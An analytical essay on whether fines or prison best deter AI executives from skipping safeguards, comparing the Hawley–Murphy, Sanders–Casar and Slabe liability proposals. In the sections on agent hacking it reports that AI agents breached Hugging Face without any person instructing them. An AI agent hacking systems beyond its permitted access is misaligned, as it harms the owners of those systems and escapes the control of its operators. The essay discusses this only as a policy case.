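The chief executive can pay the fine needed to deter him with less than 1 percent of his wealth, so the state does not need to imprison him. The release manager can pay only half of the fine needed to deter her. If each year in prison is as bad for her as losing $1 million, and she discounts the future at 5 percent a year, a term of about five and a half years would make up for the unpaid half.

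That prison term would cost the manager and the state about $5.3 million combined. The expected harm from skipping the safeguard exceeds the savings by $12.2 billion, so the threat is worth making even if it deters only one manager in a thousand.

The fine-first rule therefore suggests a fine for the boss and prison for his subordinate, which few people would accept, especially if she was following his orders. If he can overrule her and knows what she is doing, the state may need to deter only him.

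A fine could also fail to deter the chief executive. He might gain far more than $20 million if skipping the safeguard put the company ahead of its rivals, and he might care more about being first than about money. He could hide his assets too, in which case the threat of prison would give him a reason to pay.

### What 20 years in prison is worth

An executive who earns $30 million a year and would pay another $20 million to stay free loses $50 million for each year in prison. That estimate is probably high. At $14.2 million per life, an average person with 40 years left values each year at about $355,000, so this executive would value his years about 140 times as much.

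Someone who had already lost everything could not pay to avoid prison, so the $50 million measures how he weighs a year in prison against money while deciding whether to offend.

| Prison term | Equivalent loss without discounting | Equivalent loss at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $250m | $227m |
| 10 years | $500m | $405m |
| 20 years | $1bn | $654m |
| 40 years | $2bn | $901m |
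| Endless | No limit | $1.05bn |

No prison term comes close to matching a harm of $14.2 trillion, since the executive would have to serve 284,000 years even without discounting. Imprisoning his colleagues as well would not make his own sentence more severe, but it would give more people a reason to object to the decision.

Discounting also weakens the case for very long sentences. With a 20 percent chance of conviction, raising the term from 20 years to 40 increases the expected sanction from $131 million to $180 million. Keeping the term at 20 years and raising the chance of conviction to 30 percent increases it to $196 million. Older executives also have less to fear from a long maximum, since someone with 15 years to live cannot serve 20.

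Prison only has to outweigh the executive's own gain to deter him, though, and whether it does depends heavily on what the state punishes. The table compares punishing him for the catastrophe, assuming a court is certain to convict him if it happens, with punishing him for skipping the safeguard, assuming a one-in-five chance of conviction.

| What the chief executive expects to lose | Punished for the catastrophe | Punished for skipping the safeguard |
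|---|---|---|
| Value of his shares in a catastrophe | $10m | $10m |
| A $1bn fine | $1m | $200m |
| 20 years in prison | $0.65m | $131m |
| Total | $11.7m | $341m |

If the state punishes him only after a catastrophe, he skips the safeguard to gain $20 million, even though he would lose his whole fortune and 20 years of his life if the catastrophe happened. Most of his expected loss comes from the fall in the value of his shares, which would happen even if no court punished him. If the state punishes him for skipping the safeguard, either the fine or the prison term is enough to deter him, and the fine costs society less.

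Waiting until after a disaster to punish is even worse if the disaster could destroy the courts. Suppose the executive has to choose between a model with a one-in-500 chance of killing a million people and another with a one-in-1,000 chance of leaving no working government. A 20-year sentence for causing a disaster adds $1.3 million to his expected loss from the first model but nothing from the second, because no court would be left to impose it. The threat of prison therefore gives him a slight incentive to choose the model that could do far more damage.

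### Executives who keep the profits

By the time a company pays for the harm it has done, the executives responsible may have collected their bonuses and left. In *The Executive-Internalization Approach to High-Risk Corporate Behavior*, Steinbuch (2007) argued that shareholders bear the cost of a decision that mostly benefited the executives. In 2006, he had urged a Senate committee to make it a crime for executives to sell dangerously defective products knowingly or with reckless disregard for life.

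Several of his examples come from medicine. In 1982, a lawyer at the blood-products company Cutter warned that "litigation is inevitable" over the possible link between its products and AIDS, but the company added no warning for another year. After regulators approved a safer, heat-treated version, Cutter exported more than 100,000 vials of the old one. The president of another company, Alpha Therapeutic, believed its blood products were dangerous. Alpha first responded by buying more insurance and asking high-risk donors to exclude themselves. Four companies eventually paid $600 million to nearly 6,000 hemophiliacs and their beneficiaries, or about $100,000 each.

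Steinbuch also describes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device made by A.H. Robins. Two weeks after Robins acquired the rights to it, an employee warned that its string might draw bacteria into the uterus. Robins sold it anyway, and the device killed at least 17 women and injured more than 200,000. The resulting claims bankrupted the company in 1985, so here too the injurer ran out of money.

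These cases are good evidence that the prospect of lawsuits doesn't always stop executives from selling something they know to be dangerous, but weaker evidence that prison would have stopped the executives. Steinbuch chose cases in which deterrence failed, and he moves quickly from the failure of corporate liability to criminal penalties for individuals. If the problem is that executives keep the profits, the state could first take several times those profits from them.

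His proposal also requires proof that the executive knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it. Leaders of AI companies often talk about catastrophic risks in public, so prosecutors could easily show that they knew such risks existed. Prosecutors would find it harder to show that releasing a particular model was reckless, which usually means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk. A jury might not consider a one-in-a-thousand chance substantial, even if a million people could die. Prosecutors could more easily convict an executive for skipping a safeguard that the law specifically required.

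### Three proposals for AI companies

Two bills in Congress would impose criminal penalties on people or companies that build dangerous AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposed a separate offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their AI systems.

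| | Hawley–Murphy bill | Sanders–Casar bill | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces punishment | Developers and operators of AI agents | Companies, their decision-makers and other individuals | Companies that develop and deploy an AI system |
| For what | Hacking by an agent | Building or releasing superintelligence, or breaking a pause on advanced AI | Harm by an AI system above a set threshold |
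| Fault | Developers: a lack of reasonable safeguards when they knew or had reason to know the agent could hack. Operators: knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage | Recklessness, for individuals | The company must prove that it took reasonable precautions |
| Heaviest penalty | Prison | 20 years for people, dissolution for companies | Conviction of the company, with court orders |
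| Are fines exhausted before prison? | The sponsors have announced no such rule | The sponsors have announced no such rule | There is no prison term |
| Status in December 2026 | Proposed | In committee | An academic proposal |

Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Both will lapse if Congress has not passed them when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them. In September, sources told Gold (2026) that a different bill, by Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

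### Liability for hacking by AI agents

Federal hacking law generally applies only to someone who broke in knowingly or intentionally. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that this is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The Hawley–Murphy bill would address this gap by making developers responsible for their safeguards, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

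Every frontier AI company probably has reason to know that its agents can hack, because it tests them for that ability. A trial would therefore mostly be about whether the company's safeguards were reasonable. That would have been the main question after the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents.

A developer that had "reason to know" about a danger may have been merely careless, so this standard is easier to meet than Steinbuch's. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes a stricter one from Hawley, who wrote that companies should be liable for designing agents "in a reckless fashion" and that prosecutors could charge those that knew their agents were capable of crime. The difference matters more for a prison sentence than for a fine, because people are much less willing to imprison someone for carelessness.

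The sponsors also emphasize different defendants. Hawley talks mainly about companies, while Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". A company can pay for its agents' hacking, but once its money has run out, only prison for its executives adds to the penalty. To convict a chief executive, prosecutors would presumably have to connect him personally with the missing safeguards, which could be difficult when many people at the company share responsibility for a model.

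The bill is about hacking, so it would not cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon. In hacking cases, it would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue for a court order to stop a developer or operator, even if the offence was only attempted. Such an order could prevent further harm without a prison sentence or an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

Some officials are already trying to hold executives responsible in civil court. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Dickinson Wright reports that the state wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. Such an order can restrict what an executive does, but a civil suit cannot send him to prison for the alleged conduct.

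### Twenty years for building superintelligence

The Sanders–Casar bill would punish people before any harm occurs, which avoids the weakness of threatening executives with prison only after a catastrophe. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department set safety rules. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide) reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law could face fines and up to 20 years in prison.

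Superintelligence is difficult to define precisely enough for criminal law. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release introducing the bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It did not mention systems that only match human performance.

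This change narrows the definition, but a manager could still struggle to tell whether a model was illegal. Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry group, said some executives might claim to have passed the threshold already, so the bill would in practice ban AI. He also called its penalties ill-defined and probably unconstitutional, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. Max represents companies the bill would restrict, but he has a point about the definition, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

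The test of whether a system could overthrow the government has a similar difficulty, because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training and testing it. ControlAI, a group that supports restrictions on AI, praised this approach because lawmakers would not have to predict how such a system would work. The pause would be easier to enforce if the department specified which training runs needed its permission, since prosecutors would then only have to prove that a company went ahead without permission.

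Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the government could force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

Like prison, dissolving a company leaves society worse off than a fine, which only transfers money. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion holds $200 billion in cash, and investors value its future profits at $800 billion. A fine could transfer the cash to the public, and a court could transfer the rest by taking all the shares. Dissolving the company might destroy most of the $800 billion, including profits from harmless products. The fine-first rule therefore implies that the state should take the shares before resorting to dissolution.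 Dissolution makes more sense if nobody could run the business safely, but even then the state could shut down the dangerous part and sell the rest.

The prison term could deter a chief executive whom neither penalty against the company would. If most of his money were in other investments, he might accept the loss of his shares, but he would still have to serve his own sentence. The bill's sponsors compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

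### Convicting the company

Slabe based his proposed offence on a British law that makes large organizations guilty of failing to prevent fraud committed for their benefit, unless they prove they had reasonable procedures to stop it. Prosecutors would have to show that a company's AI system caused harm above a threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. The company could then avoid conviction by proving it had taken reasonable precautions.

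Making the company prove its precautions should raise the chance of conviction, p, because the company holds most of the evidence. It also removes the need to decide what an AI system intended. Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system as the company's employee, so that its conduct counted as the company's own. Slabe objects that this would ignore how careful the company had been. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes strict liability offences for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk, under which even a careful company could be guilty.

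A conviction adds little deterrence for a company that already stands to lose everything. But it could allow a court to order the company to withdraw a model, or to put the company on probation and supervise its safety program. These powers would be most useful after a smaller incident, while there is still time to prevent a catastrophe. The harm threshold should therefore be low enough to include such incidents.

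Slabe's offence would not imprison managers, but a legislature could draw on the precedents he cites to extend it to them. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees. An officer could be convicted without knowing about the violation, but had a defence if he could show he was powerless to prevent it. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe also led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that carry up to 25 years in prison for officers whose negligence causes a death.

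### The risk to useful work

Opponents say that these penalties would discourage companies from developing AI that benefits people. *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a commentary on the conservative news site RedState, argues that heavy liability would hold back American companies in their competition with China. It compares the Hawley–Murphy bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away.

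The comparison to a car used in a bank robbery fits a model that a human hacker misuses, although even then the developer would be liable only if it lacked reasonable safeguards. It doesn't fit the Hugging Face breach, in which the agents broke in without any person telling them to.

The worry about discouraging useful work is more serious, particularly when the penalty falls on an individual. Suppose a safe model would earn the company $500 million, of which the chief executive's share is $5 million. If he has a 1 percent chance of wrongly receiving a 20-year sentence, his expected loss is $6.5 million, more than his share, so he cancels the model. The company would have released it if it faced the same chance of a $654 million fine. The executive bears the whole prison term but receives only a small part of what the model earns, and customers who would have benefited have no say in his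 decision.

The threat of prison might also drive cautious people out of these jobs and leave the jobs to people who worry less about prison. A manager who fears prosecution after an accident may try to hide it, unless hiding it carries a heavier penalty than reporting it.

Requiring proof of fault makes wrongful convictions less likely. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that legal experts on a congressional panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. Slabe rejects strict criminal liability partly because it would convict careful companies along with careless ones and deter useful work. His own rule reduces that problem, but a careful company could still lose if it couldn't prove it had been careful.

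How much a law discourages useful work also depends on how clearly it says what people must do. A manager can easily check whether a regulator has approved a training run, so a long prison sentence for starting one without approval should worry few people who intend to obey. It is much harder to predict whether a jury will find a company's safeguards "reasonable". For that offence, the state could limit personal penalties to fines and forfeited shares unless a manager knew that the safeguards were inadequate.
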